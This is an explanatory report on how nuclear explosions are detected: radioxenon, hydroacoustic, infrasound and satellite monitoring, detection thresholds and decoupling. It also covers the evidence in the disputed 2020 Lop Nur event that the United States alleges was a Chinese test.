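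To find where the gas came from, analysts use atmospheric transport modelling, which calculates the paths of air from weather data. They can run the model backwards from a station to map the places the air had passed over, or forwards from a suspicious seismic event to predict which stations the gas should reach and when. Samples without xenon help rule places out. Backtracking gives only a rough location, so the method works best when seismologists already have a place and time for an event and need to determine whether it was nuclear.

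Nuclear reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon. The isotope plants irradiate uranium for a few days, then dissolve it to extract molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for scans. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon. Because the uranium is irradiated so briefly, this xenon has a mixture of isotopes more like that from an explosion than xenon from a power station does. The National Research Council reported that analysts in Vienna, who rank each detection from 1 to 5, typically gave the highest rank to a few detections each year that came from such plants. Weather models and records of the plants' releases can explain many of these detections, but a faint trace of xenon in a region with several plants may still have more than one plausible source.

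### What six tests released

North Korea's tests are the best trial of xenon monitoring because their times and locations are known. In *Review of scientific publications on radioxenon signals at IMS stations*, Kalinowski, Bourgouin and colleagues at the CTBTO assessed the published evidence for all six.

| Test | Xenon at IMS stations | Days after the test | Link to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Yellowknife, Canada | 12–16 | Clear |
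| 25 May 2009 | None | – | – |
| 12 February 2013 | Takasaki, Japan, and Ussuriysk, Russia | 55–60 | Clear, though other sources not excluded |
| 6 January 2016 | Three stations | 36–48 | Possible |
| 9 September 2016 | None | – | – |
| 3 September 2017 | Ussuriysk, Russia | 32–53 | Possible, not conclusive |

The first test was the smallest, at less than a kiloton, yet it led to the quickest detection of xenon. No xenon was detected after the second, which was several times larger. Whether xenon escapes evidently depends on the rock and on how well the testers sealed the tunnel, and the size of the explosion is a poor guide to whether it will.

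North Korea's 2013 test shows how radioactive gas, seismic records and weather modelling can be combined. For three weeks after the test, stations in and around Japan found nothing significant, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) report *Detection of radionuclides from the third nuclear test ban by North Korea*. On 8 and 9 April, the station at Takasaki, about 1,000 km from the test site, measured abnormal amounts of xenon-133 and xenon-131m together. By then, eleven half-lives after the explosion, only about one part in 2,000 of the original xenon-133 was left. The ratio of the two isotopes indicated nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier, and the seismic record dated the test to 55 days earlier. Weather modelling identified the test site as a possible source. CTBTO (2013) still cautioned that a reactor could have released the gas under certain conditions, though it knew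 of no such release.

The evidence from 2017 is much weaker, and official statements about it conflict. Ten days after the test, South Korea's nuclear safety commission announced that its detectors, on land and off the east coast, had found xenon-133 thirteen times and that the gas came from the test, according to Reuters' *South Korea confirms traces of radioactive gas from N. Korea's nuclear test*. In April 2018 the CTBTO stated that it had detected no radioactivity from the explosion or its aftershocks. Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, modelled the weather and found evidence against the test site being the source of the September xenon. They suggested that people had read too much into the early detections, but found that xenon at Ussuriysk in October might have leaked from the site. Without a second isotope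 to date it, xenon-133 is weak evidence of a test in a region with so many reactors. The world accepts the 2017 event as a nuclear test mainly because of its size, its location and North Korea's announcement.

Kalinowski and colleagues also checked how the CTBTO's routine flags performed. All ten samples behind the clear detections of 2006 and 2013 contained unusually high concentrations of xenon-133, but none had isotope ratios in the range that the automatic check assigns to nuclear explosions, probably because the shortest-lived isotopes had already decayed. Later studies linked another 132 samples to North Korean tests, and only 11 of these contained unusual amounts. The 50 samples behind the January 2016 case include 23 with no radioactive xenon at all, which the researchers used to narrow down the source. These analysts knew where and when to look, and Kalinowski and colleagues ask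 how they would recognise a test that nobody had announced. Denser coverage should help, and the CTBTO has placed transportable xenon detectors in Japan, which form a regional network with the stations at Takasaki and Ussuriysk in the path of the prevailing winds from Asia.

### Sound in the sea

Sound travels very far in the ocean because it moves more slowly in a layer about a kilometre down than in the water above or below. Sound waves that stray from this layer bend back into it, so they lose little energy at the surface or the seabed. Six of the IMS's eleven hydroacoustic stations have underwater microphones, called hydrophones, in this layer. The other five use seismometers on steep-sided islands to record the vibration when the sound strikes the slope.

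In 2014 the station off Robinson Crusoe Island, Chile, recorded gas bubbles bursting from an underwater volcano near the Mariana Islands, 15,000 km away. Because sound travels so far in water, eleven stations can cover the oceans, while the seismic network needs 170. The National Research Council put the detection threshold for explosions in water at 10 tonnes or less worldwide, and below one tonne in most of the ocean.

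Analysts recognise an underwater explosion by its high frequencies, which most earthquakes lack, and by a repeating pulse from the bubble of hot gas, which swells and shrinks as it rises. They cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one using hydrophones alone, but large chemical explosions at sea are very rare, and a nuclear one would release a great deal of radioactivity into the water and the air. The combined evidence is so much less ambiguous at sea than underground.

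The network is so small that it has almost no spare capacity, and repairs at sea are slow. A tsunami destroyed the Robinson Crusoe station in 2010, and the CTBTO got it working again only in 2014. In June 2017 the CTBTO certified the eleventh station, on the French Crozet Islands, after nearly 20 years of difficulties, and declared the hydroacoustic network complete. But the northern group of hydrophones at the Diego Garcia station in the Indian Ocean had been out of service since March 2014, when a cable broke 189 km from shore. The station kept its certificate because its southern group still worked. Engineers repaired the northern group in 2026, and CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* announced full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. A count of certified stations can therefore overstate how much of the network is working.

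### Sound in the air

Explosions in the atmosphere also produce infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. It fades slowly and can circle the Earth in about 40 hours. Each infrasound station has an array of 4 to 15 microbarometers, which measure tiny changes in air pressure. As with seismic arrays, the order in which the wave reaches the sensors shows the direction it came from.

The largest event this network had recorded by 2015 was the meteor that broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia on 15 February 2013. Its infrasound went round the world several times, and one station in Alaska recorded it three times. According to Oleson, CTBTO scientists worked out early on that it was probably a meteor, because the direction of the sound was changing at the nearest stations, which meant the source was moving.

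An underground test can also produce infrasound if it shakes the surface hard enough to push the air above it. Assink, Averbuch and colleagues (2018), in *A seismo-acoustic analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test*, studied such a signal at a Russian array, the only infrasound station that the CTBTO linked to the test in its first analysis. Infrasound is most useful for explosions above ground. The National Research Council expected the network, with all 60 stations working, to detect a one-kiloton explosion over 90 to 95 per cent of the Earth's surface. The CTBTO had certified 54 stations by the end of 2025, and the United States installed another in Antarctica in February 2026.

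Infrasound is hard to interpret because many other things produce it, including volcanoes, storms, aircraft and rockets. Wind also bends the sound as it travels. In its early years, the data centre sometimes had to switch off its automatic infrasound processing because it produced too many false alarms. Processing has since improved with methods designed for the atmosphere rather than borrowed from seismology. An infrasound record gives an explosion's time, direction and rough size, but it cannot show whether the explosion was nuclear.

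### Aircraft and satellites

States may also use their own sensors, which treaties call national technical means. The American system is the most extensive and includes seismometers, hydrophones, aircraft and satellites. The National Research Council considered it superior to the IMS, partly because the United States can focus on the countries it worries about. Much of the system is classified, so American officials often cannot show other governments the evidence behind a claim. The Council therefore thought the IMS was valuable to the United States, since every member state can examine the same data.

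The US Air Force's WC-135 aircraft collect radioactive dust on filter paper and store air in pressurised spheres, so that a laboratory can look for xenon. Unlike a fixed station, they can be sent to where forecasters expect the wind to have carried the gas. After North Korea's first test, an American sample from 11 October 2006, two days after the explosion, contained radioactive debris. The xenon did not reach the monitoring station at Yellowknife until 21 October. On 16 October, the Director of National Intelligence announced that the sample "confirms" an underground nuclear explosion. After the 2009 test, the seismic evidence was stronger but no radioactive debris was reported, and the same office said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted a nuclear test.

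Satellites detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere by their light, which comes in two flashes within a fraction of a second. The fireball produces the first flash. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the fireball, and as that air cools the light emerges again. The delay between the flashes increases with the yield. The United States has flash detectors on its GPS satellites and on missile-warning satellites in higher orbits. Other sensors pick up the electromagnetic pulse, the explosion's burst of radio energy. They now work independently of the optical sensors, so each type can confirm the other's detections. Satellites also carry radiation detectors for explosions in space. None of these sensors can detect an explosion deep underground, where the rock absorbs the light and the pulse.

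Satellite images can show how an underground test changed the surface. Optical images of Mount Mantap after the 2017 test showed landslides and water flowing from a tunnel entrance. Images taken over months or years can also reveal new roads, drilling and tunnels at a test site, and they play a part in the dispute over Lop Nur. A state that digs a tunnel, however, may want it for experiments that the treaty allows.

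Radar satellites can measure the damage. They send out microwaves and build an image from the echoes, by day or night and through cloud. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, compared detailed images that the German satellite TerraSAR-X had taken before and after the explosion. They tracked how far small features had shifted and combined four viewing angles to work out the movement in three dimensions. Parts of the mountain had moved up to 3.5 metres sideways, away from the summit, and the top had sunk about half a metre.

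A model of an expanding and then partly collapsing cavity reproduced the sideways movement but predicted too much uplift. The researchers had to add a slow settling of the broken rock, which seismometers had missed because it made almost no seismic waves. If the rock is uniform, the model located the explosion to within 50 metres, whereas the CTBTO's seismic ellipse covered 109 square kilometres. The researchers also placed the later collapse about 700 metres south of the explosion and concluded that part of the tunnel system had probably fallen in.

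Radar did much less to determine the yield. Wang and colleagues combined the depth from the radar model with seismic data and estimated the yield at most likely 191 kilotons, within a range of 120 to 304. Gaebler and colleagues, who put the explosion somewhat deeper, derived about 400 kilotons from seismic magnitude and warned that the shape of the mountain may have inflated the figure. The 2017 test was also an easy case for radar because it was large. Few studies have examined surface movement from the earlier North Korean tests.

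### The flash of 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. Vela satellites had recorded about forty double flashes before, all from nuclear tests. If this one also came from a test, the yield was probably no more than a few kilotons.

The satellite was ten years old, and its sensor for electromagnetic pulses had failed, so nothing on board could confirm the flash. Its two light sensors also gave readings of the second pulse's brightness that differed more than in earlier tests. American aircraft flew 25 missions to look for debris and found none. A White House panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the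 satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

Others in the government disagreed. The US Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sounds that it thought came from an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee had also measured traces of iodine-131, a short-lived fission product, in the thyroids of Australian sheep that had grazed in the open after the flash. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reanalysed the iodine and sound records and argued that together they pointed to a nuclear test.

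The case for a test is now stronger than the case for a meteoroid, which would explain only the flash and leave the iodine and the underwater sound as coincidences. But the iodine traces were faint, the sound records were not made for detecting tests, and no state has admitted responsibility. Much of the American evidence stayed secret for decades, so outside scientists could not check it soon after the event. The IMS did not exist in 1979. Today a kiloton-sized explosion over the same ocean would very probably leave signals at its hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations, and every member state would receive the data.

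## How small an explosion can be detected?

North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less than a kiloton, and 22 seismic stations recorded it. It is less certain how well the network would detect an explosion five or fifty times smaller. Published estimates of the smallest detectable explosion range from less than one tonne to 500 tonnes. They conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different places, sets of stations and standards of proof. All of them assume that nobody has tried to muffle the explosion.

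### What a threshold means

A detection threshold is the smallest event that a network will record, usually given as a magnitude. The number means little without the probability of detection, the number of stations required and the location of the event. The National Research Council defines the threshold as the magnitude at which there is a 90 per cent chance that enough stations, normally three, will record the event to locate it. By that definition, its 2012 report put the threshold of the IMS's primary stations at magnitude 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa.

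The network detects some smaller explosions, but the chance of detection falls quickly with size. At magnitude 3.0, it is about 10 per cent in the same region. In rock that carries P waves well, as in Kazakhstan, the magnitudes with 90 and 10 per cent chances of detection correspond to yields of about 90 and 35 tonnes.

The National Research Council points out that a state planning a secret test would hardly choose a yield just below the one that monitors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting, because it would almost certainly be caught. It would want a small chance of detection over its whole series of tests. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, the chance that n tests all escape is 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 per cent for two tests, 73 per cent for three and less than half for seven. This calculation treats the tests as independent, which probably overstates the chance of escaping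 notice, because once seismologists have found one explosion, they can use its record as a template to search their archives for the others.

A threshold of this kind describes what a network can detect in general. After an accusation, people want to know the largest event that could have occurred in a particular region and period without being detected, which Schaff and Kim (2012) call a monitoring threshold.

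In 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer argued that radioactive gas pointed to small secret tests in North Korea in April and May 2010. Seismologists searched the records of a station in north-east China for the five days in question, using the known North Korean tests as templates. They found no matching signal and concluded that no well-coupled explosion above about a tonne had taken place near the test site on those days. In 2015 Zhang and Wen reported a tiny event on another day, 12 May 2010, and identified it as a low-yield nuclear test. The argument by then was about what had caused the recorded signal.

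Thresholds also change from hour to hour as stations fail or background noise rises. The CTBTO's data centre therefore estimates the primary network's threshold every ten seconds, again requiring three stations and 90 per cent confidence. *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kværna, Johansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets member states look up these estimates for any place and period. It also proposes adding an upper limit on the size of any event the network could have missed, which would help governments judge an allegation without relying on trust alone.

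### Five hundred tonnes

No network of distant sensors can detect the very smallest explosions. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, therefore overstated what its network can do when he said on 30 October 2025, just after President Trump's order on testing, that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet".

The CTBTO became more precise in February 2026, when American officials accused China of a small test in 2020. On 6 February it gave its limit for "detecting" events as approximately 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In a second statement, on 17 February, it changed "detecting" to "identifying". The distinction matters because the network had recorded two events far below 500 tonnes near Lop Nur in June 2020, but the CTBTO could not establish with confidence what had caused them.

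Floyd was even franker on 29 April, telling reporters at the United Nations, "We are way less confident below that threshold", according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. Floyd added that the organisation needed to do more work on small yields. Floyd also rejected claims on social media that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 had been secret tests, since the CTBTO's analysis had found them entirely consistent with earthquakes. An August essay published by APLN (2026), an Asia-Pacific network that works on nuclear disarmament, also gives the 500-tonne figure.

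The February statements do not explain how the figure was derived, but it is close to what the National Research Council's worldwide threshold of magnitude 3.8 implies for rock that absorbs P waves. By the fixed-depth relation between magnitude and yield, that threshold corresponds to about 560 tonnes in such rock and about 220 tonnes in rock that transmits P waves well. A guarantee of detection everywhere must use a figure near the top of that range.

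The calculation uses the 38 primary stations that were sending data in late 2007. The CTBTO has certified several more since. The Council expected the complete network to lower the threshold by another 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia and much of Africa.

Estimates based on station noise give similar results. Seismologists took the average background noise at each IMS station in 2013 and worked out how strong a P wave would have to be to exceed it by a factor of three. They then calculated the smallest magnitude that would produce such a wave at three or more stations. For the primary network, this threshold averaged about 4.0 over the globe, which corresponds to a yield of roughly 350 to 890 tonnes depending on the rock. It was 3.9 in the northern hemisphere and 4.2 in the southern, which has fewer stations, although the hydrophones make up much of the difference in the southern oceans.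 Adding the auxiliary stations lowered the average by about 0.1.

These noise estimates are cautious. They assume that the source is an earthquake, and the threshold for an explosion would be about 0.2 lower. They also use fairly low frequencies, whereas many stations on old, quiet rock record weak events best at higher frequencies. Work at NORSAR without this limitation gave a threshold of magnitude 3.7 or lower everywhere, and as low as 3.0 in parts of Europe, Central Asia and North America. The noise calculation is perhaps most useful for showing how robust the network is. Removing half of the primary stations at random raised the average threshold by only about 0.2, and the threshold hardly changed between day and night or between summer and winter.

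### Much lower figures at known test sites

The National Academies noted in 2002 that the CTBTO must treat all countries more or less equally. A government that monitors only a few countries can use every station near them, including those outside the IMS.

The 2012 report estimated that stations within 1,600 km lower the detection threshold to about magnitude 2.8, or 20 tonnes for a well-coupled explosion, in the countries of most concern to the United States. The report describes the American system's actual capability only in a classified version.

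The Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya is the best-documented example. The National Research Council put the detection threshold there at magnitude 2.0 to 2.5, which corresponds to 5 to 15 tonnes for a well-coupled explosion. Four seismic arrays in Norway, Finland and on Spitsbergen monitor the site, and Norway and the United States have worked together on this monitoring for decades. Software calculates when a wave from Novaya Zemlya should reach each array and discards signals that arrive at other times. The Spitsbergen array is usually the most sensitive of the four, but under IMS rules it is an auxiliary station, so the data centre in Vienna may use its data only after other stations have detected an event. Norwegian seismologists can therefore detect smaller explosions with these arrays than the CTBTO can.

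Converting a magnitude to a yield in tonnes is less certain than measuring the magnitude, because seismologists have few explosions below a kiloton with known yields to calibrate against.

Template matching gives the lowest detection thresholds. *International Monitoring System Correlation Detection at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2015) reports how researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, tried it on IMS arrays. With the right template, the array at Mina in Nevada detected a chemical explosion of well under one tonne at the old American test site. The two arrays nearest to North Korea's site, in Russia and South Korea, could reach similarly low thresholds. Neither result applies where there is no template.

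| Area | Magnitude | Yield if well coupled | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | not stated | about 500 tonnes | CTBTO, 2026; events it can identify as consistent with a nuclear test |
| Whole world | 3.8 | 220–560 tonnes | National Research Council, 2012; primary stations of 2007, 90 per cent confidence |
| Asia, Europe, North Africa | 3.4 | 90–220 tonnes | The same stations and confidence |
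| Countries of concern to the United States | 2.8 | about 20 tonnes | Stations within 1,600 km, including many outside the IMS |
| Novaya Zemlya | 2.0–2.5 | 5–15 tonnes | Four nearby arrays, 90 per cent confidence |
| Nevada test site | not stated | under 1 tonne | Livermore, 2015; a chemical explosion and a matching template |

The 2002 report had already reached similar numbers by calculating how the finished network would perform. As the National Research Council described it in 2012, the report predicted that the IMS would detect and identify explosions of a kiloton or more in every environment with high confidence, and would detect underground explosions of 10 to 100 tonnes. It also warned that an on-site inspection might be needed to prove that an explosion of less than a few kilotons was nuclear. The 2012 committee confirmed the detection figures from operating experience and repeated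 the warning.

Lower thresholds also mean more events to explain. About 21 seismic events a day exceed magnitude 4, and the number grows roughly tenfold with each unit below that. In August 1997 an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya led to American press reports of a possible Russian test. Data from Norway, Finland and Spitsbergen soon placed it under the Kara Sea, well to the south-east of the test site, and later work confirmed that it was a small earthquake. The Council's seismologists examined every such claim about Novaya Zemlya since 1995 and found an earthquake each time. Worldwide, they counted fewer than one event a year that was hard to identify, few enough for inspectors to visit each one if the treaty were in force.

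### Muffled explosions

All these yields assume a well-coupled explosion. A state could instead decouple the explosion by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, where most of the energy would raise the gas pressure and much less would shake the ground. The strength of this effect, called the decoupling factor, is the real yield divided by the yield inferred from the seismic signal.

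The highest decoupling factor on record is about 70, from the 1966 US test Sterling. A 380-tonne nuclear device fired in a salt cavity produced seismic waves that matched those of a well-coupled explosion of 5.4 tonnes. For other rock, the National Research Council expected a factor of 20 to 40. The Council gave several reasons why a tester could not count on such reductions at every yield, which would cancel most of the progress in monitoring since the 1990s if it were possible.

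There is little evidence on how well a cavity muffles the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion. Sterling and a Soviet test of 1976 are the only two clear cases with nuclear devices, and both used cavities that much larger nuclear explosions had left in salt. Tests in hard rock have used only chemical explosives, ten tonnes at most, which release their energy in a far less concentrated form. Calculations have overestimated the reduction in signal by a factor of 1.8 to 4, and the Council suspected that cracks and other irregularities in real rock caused the discrepancy.

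The muffling also seems to weaken as the yield grows. The Soviet test, which was above a kiloton, muffled the signal by a factor of only 10 to 20, and nobody fully understands why. The engineering gets harder at higher yields too, and the Council thought intelligence agencies would probably notice some of the work.

Decoupling suppresses low-frequency waves more than the high-frequency ones that nearby stations record, so the growth of regional networks makes up for part of the lost signal. Decoupling may also make radioactive gas harder to contain. A well-coupled explosion heats and deforms the rock around it, which helps to seal the gas in, while a fully decoupled one leaves existing cracks unchanged. Radioactive xenon can therefore reveal a test that would be hard to identify from seismic data.

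For somebody planning a test, uncertainty about how much the signal will be reduced is worse than a low average reduction would be. A tester who counted on a reduction by a factor of 40 and got 10 would produce a signal with four times the expected apparent yield, and would find out only after the explosion.

The Council concluded that a tester in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton, even with full decoupling, to keep the chance of detection at 10 per cent or less. The 2002 report had estimated that a state could confidently hide a test of at most one or two kilotons. The 2012 figure for well-monitored places is a few hundred tonnes at most. These estimates are uncertain because they rest on the same few experiments. That uncertainty should deter a tester, but it also prevents monitors from saying exactly how large an explosion they could miss,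 and it allows very different interpretations of a single faint signal.

### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

The Council recommended in 2012 that the United States study decoupling in different kinds of rock with modern computing and new experiments. The Nevada explosion of 30 September 2026 was part of that work. According to the NNSA, it was intended especially to improve detection of decoupled explosions, the type of test that Washington says China carried out in 2020.

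The experimenters set off chemical explosives in a tunnel, together with radioactive tracers. They recorded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, gas and tracer samplers, and weather stations. Measuring several kinds of signal makes sense because a cavity that weakens the seismic waves may not weaken the others by the same amount. The NNSA will use the data to check its computer models and improve the software that detects explosions.

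The announcement contained no results, so it is too early to tell how much the experiment will lower any detection threshold. Using chemical explosives also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because their energy is less concentrated than that of a nuclear explosion, which was one of the Council's reasons for distrusting comparisons between the two. Still, a well-instrumented explosion adds a good deal to the small amount of existing data.

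### Can anyone verify zero?

Critics of the treaty point out that it bans explosions of every yield, including those below these thresholds. Spring and Dodge (2013) argue in *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* that the IMS is useful but "not sufficient to verify compliance with a zero-yield treaty". Their paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, quotes the 2012 report's figures of a few kilotons worldwide and a few hundred tons at well-monitored locations.

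The figures are accurate, but Spring and Dodge present them as the yields below which the IMS cannot detect explosions. In the report, they are the yields below which attempts to conceal an explosion are credible. The detection threshold for an ordinary, well-coupled explosion is about a tenth as high. The argument still holds, because a state secretly breaking the treaty would probably try to conceal its test.

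Spring and Dodge also object that the Council assumed a cheat would use a well-monitored test site. They cite Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia National Laboratories, who said in 2012 that American intelligence agencies thought otherwise. The Council had given a separate, higher detection threshold for the rest of the world. It accepted that a state might test away from its known site, where detection is somewhat weaker, but argued that developing a new weapon takes several tests and a lot of measuring equipment, which are hard to hide anywhere. This argument is weaker for a single test than for a long programme. The Council acknowledged that one test could be worth the risk to a state that wanted to confirm the repair of a warhead or prove its first device.

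The two sides hardly differ on the smallest explosions. The National Research Council judged that remote sensors would probably not detect tests below about a tonne. Nobody without access to the Russian and Chinese sites could establish by physical means whether such tests were taking place. Spring and Dodge went further, asserting that Russia, and perhaps China, was conducting low-yield experiments at the time.

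The disagreement is about what verification is for. If monitors must be able to catch every violation, no existing or planned network is good enough for a zero-yield ban. The Academies instead asked whether a violation too small to detect could change the military balance.

### What a state could gain from an undetected test

The 2012 committee included Bruce Tarter, a former director of Livermore, and others with long experience of the American weapons programme. It judged the value of a test by its yield and by how much the testing state already knew.

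Below a tonne, it identified no significant advantage for a state that tested, apart from a possible improvement in warhead safety. It made a partial exception for Russia, which inherited a long Soviet record of very small tests. Further tests of that size might help Russia maintain or modernise its weapons. Between one and 100 tonnes, where detection depends heavily on where the test takes place, an experienced state could also work on low-yield weapons. From 100 tonnes to a kiloton, such a state could try out some compact weapons and check untested designs and computer codes. Monitors would probably detect a test of this size unless the state muffled it.

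The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* applied the same ranges to the alleged Chinese test of 2020. A test of a few hundred tonnes would have had quite a different value to China than one with a yield barely above zero, so how much the alleged test matters depends on its disputed size.

The committee thought that even Russia or China would be unlikely to hide a test above one kiloton, and tests of that size matter most for strategic weapons. To deploy a new type of weapon outside the range of its past tests, either country would need several explosions of more than a kiloton, which monitors would probably detect. Another state that wanted modern hydrogen bombs would also need such explosions. The states best able to hide smaller tests already have large arsenals and long test records, and would gain the least from those tests.

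The committee believed, however, that a country with no bomb could build and deploy a simple fission weapon with confidence and without any test, if it had enough uranium or plutonium. This conflicts with Floyd's remark, which Newsday reported in spring 2026, that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test it and that everyone would know. Monitoring explosions is a much stronger check on advanced weapons than on crude ones, for which control of the nuclear material matters more.

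The committee concluded that undetected testing by a rival would not oblige the United States to test again, because it already has, or could produce, weapons that match anything the rival might develop this way. The National Research Council wrote in its summary that the country could respond equally well with or without the treaty. This conclusion concerns American needs and is less reassuring for allies on Russia's borders, whom new battlefield weapons would threaten first, though the committee added that Russia could almost certainly build those from old designs without testing. The committee was much less definite about China. It found it "unclear" how China might use low-yield tests in modernising its arsenal, and it wrote before the rapid expansion of Chinese nuclear forces in the 2020s.

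## What happened at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020?

At 09:18 universal time on 22 June 2020, a weak seismic signal reached the station at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan. It came from the region around Lop Nur, in north-west China, where China used to test its nuclear weapons. The signal attracted no public attention until February 2026, when the United States presented it as evidence of a secret nuclear test. China denied the charge. Nobody has publicly shown that the event was a nuclear explosion or ruled it out.

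### The American accusation

The United States was suspicious of activity at Lop Nur before the 22 June signal. The State Department's annual compliance report of August 2019 said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to the Arms Control Association, but did not conclude that China had broken its commitments. The 2020 report, drafted before 22 June, described heavy activity and extensive digging at the site, and said that China often blocked data from the monitoring stations on its territory.

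Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the direct accusation on 6 February 2026 in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before. In the published text, DiNanno's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he claimed that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He also claimed that China had been preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", but he did not say that the 2020 explosion was that large. The state newspaper China Daily nonetheless interpreted the speech that way in Zhou's *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (2026).

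On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km away, had measured an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test grounds (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything other than "a singular explosion" (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

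Six days later Yeaw told the Conference on Disarmament that the estimated yield was 10 tonnes if the explosion was nuclear, or 5 tonnes if it was chemical, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. The chemical figure is lower because a chemical charge turns more of its energy into seismic waves than a nuclear device of the same yield. Yeaw's estimate is reasonable for magnitude 2.75. The relation for well-coupled explosions in Kazakhstan gives about 5 tonnes, and the fixed-depth relation gives about 22.

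However, the 10-tonne estimate assumes an explosion in close contact with hard rock, and the United States claims that China muffled this one. If so, the yield was larger, but the seismic record cannot show by how much. The accusation therefore does not establish a yield for the event, and on 17 February Yeaw declined to give one.

### China's denial

China rejected the whole accusation without discussing the seismic record. On 11 February the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and a "fabrication of pretexts" for an American return to testing. He urged the United States to renew the moratorium that the five established nuclear powers observe. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking "nuclear hegemony" and evading its own duty to disarm, according to *China* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN. When Yeaw repeated the charge in Geneva, China's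 ambassador "resolutely" rejected it as unfounded, The Gazette (2026) reported.

China's suspicion about American motives has some basis, because DiNanno gave the alleged test as part of the reason for President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis". In August 2026 Yeaw was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations for explosive testing, according to Salem's *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (2026). But a motive for the accusation does not show that it is false, and China has offered no other explanation for the signal.

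### A faint signal at one station

On 6 February the CTBTO appeared to side with China when its head, Robert Floyd, said that the monitoring system "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. On 17 February Floyd announced that the system had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw had named. The CTBTO could not establish their cause because they were far below the 500 tonnes at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion.

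Floyd's statements can both be true, since a network may record a signal without being able to recognise it as an explosion. But the first misled many readers, who took it to mean that the instruments had recorded nothing. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, says it is unclear why the CTBTO waited more than ten days to mention the two events.

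The network's primary stations usually fail to locate even magnitude 3.0 events in Asia, so its difficulty with an event this small is unsurprising. NORSAR found that only the station in Kazakhstan had recorded it.

A single array can still give a rough direction and distance, but at 720 km an error of five degrees in the direction moves the estimated source by about 60 km. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 km apart, and Osugi notes that both points are well over 100 km from the test site. A location based on one weak recording is too uncertain to contradict the American account or to place the event at the test site.

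NORSAR also found strong P waves and weak S waves, the pattern expected of an explosion. It estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes, which overlaps with Yeaw's figure. But it cautioned that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, especially when only one station records them. An earthquake sends out weaker S waves in some directions than in others, and a station in one of those directions will record something that resembles an explosion. Seismologists normally deal with this by averaging over stations on different sides of the source. The signal at Makanchi was also weak, which makes the measured ratio of P to S waves less certain. Ben Dando, who leads NORSAR's seismology and verification work, told Brumfiel that there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way.

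Yeaw also compared the event with historic explosions and earthquakes, and told the Geneva conference that it was "a probable explosion". Yeaw said it looked like a single blast rather than the series of charges that mines usually fire. That helps to exclude an ordinary mine blast, but not an earthquake or a single buried chemical charge. Christopher Wright, the physicist who had helped to reanalyse the evidence on the 1979 flash, told the magazine Science that a few tonnes of chemical explosive could have produced the shaking, and that nothing disclosed about the signal was "uniquely explosive" (*Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, 2026).

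### One event or two?

The United States describes a single explosion, but the CTBTO counted two events. An explosion followed by a collapse can produce two events, as in North Korea in 2017, but small earthquakes also often occur in quick succession.

The German foreign policy institute SWP thinks the two signals support the American claim. Its paper *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026) describes the second signal as the probable collapse of an underground cavity after a muffled explosion. The paper also says the record matches neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mine blast, which is a firmer conclusion than NORSAR or the CTBTO has given. A collapse would have to happen where the explosion did. The CTBTO's coordinates are too uncertain to rule out a shared location, but they do not support one.

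Another difficulty is that the trace Yeaw showed in Geneva contains an earlier signal. Steven Gibbons, who had led the study of the 2022 earthquake near Lop Nur, pointed out on social media that this signal arrived from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one that the Americans had lined up with the first P waves of known earthquakes. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes his observation and notes that he had not yet reached a conclusion.

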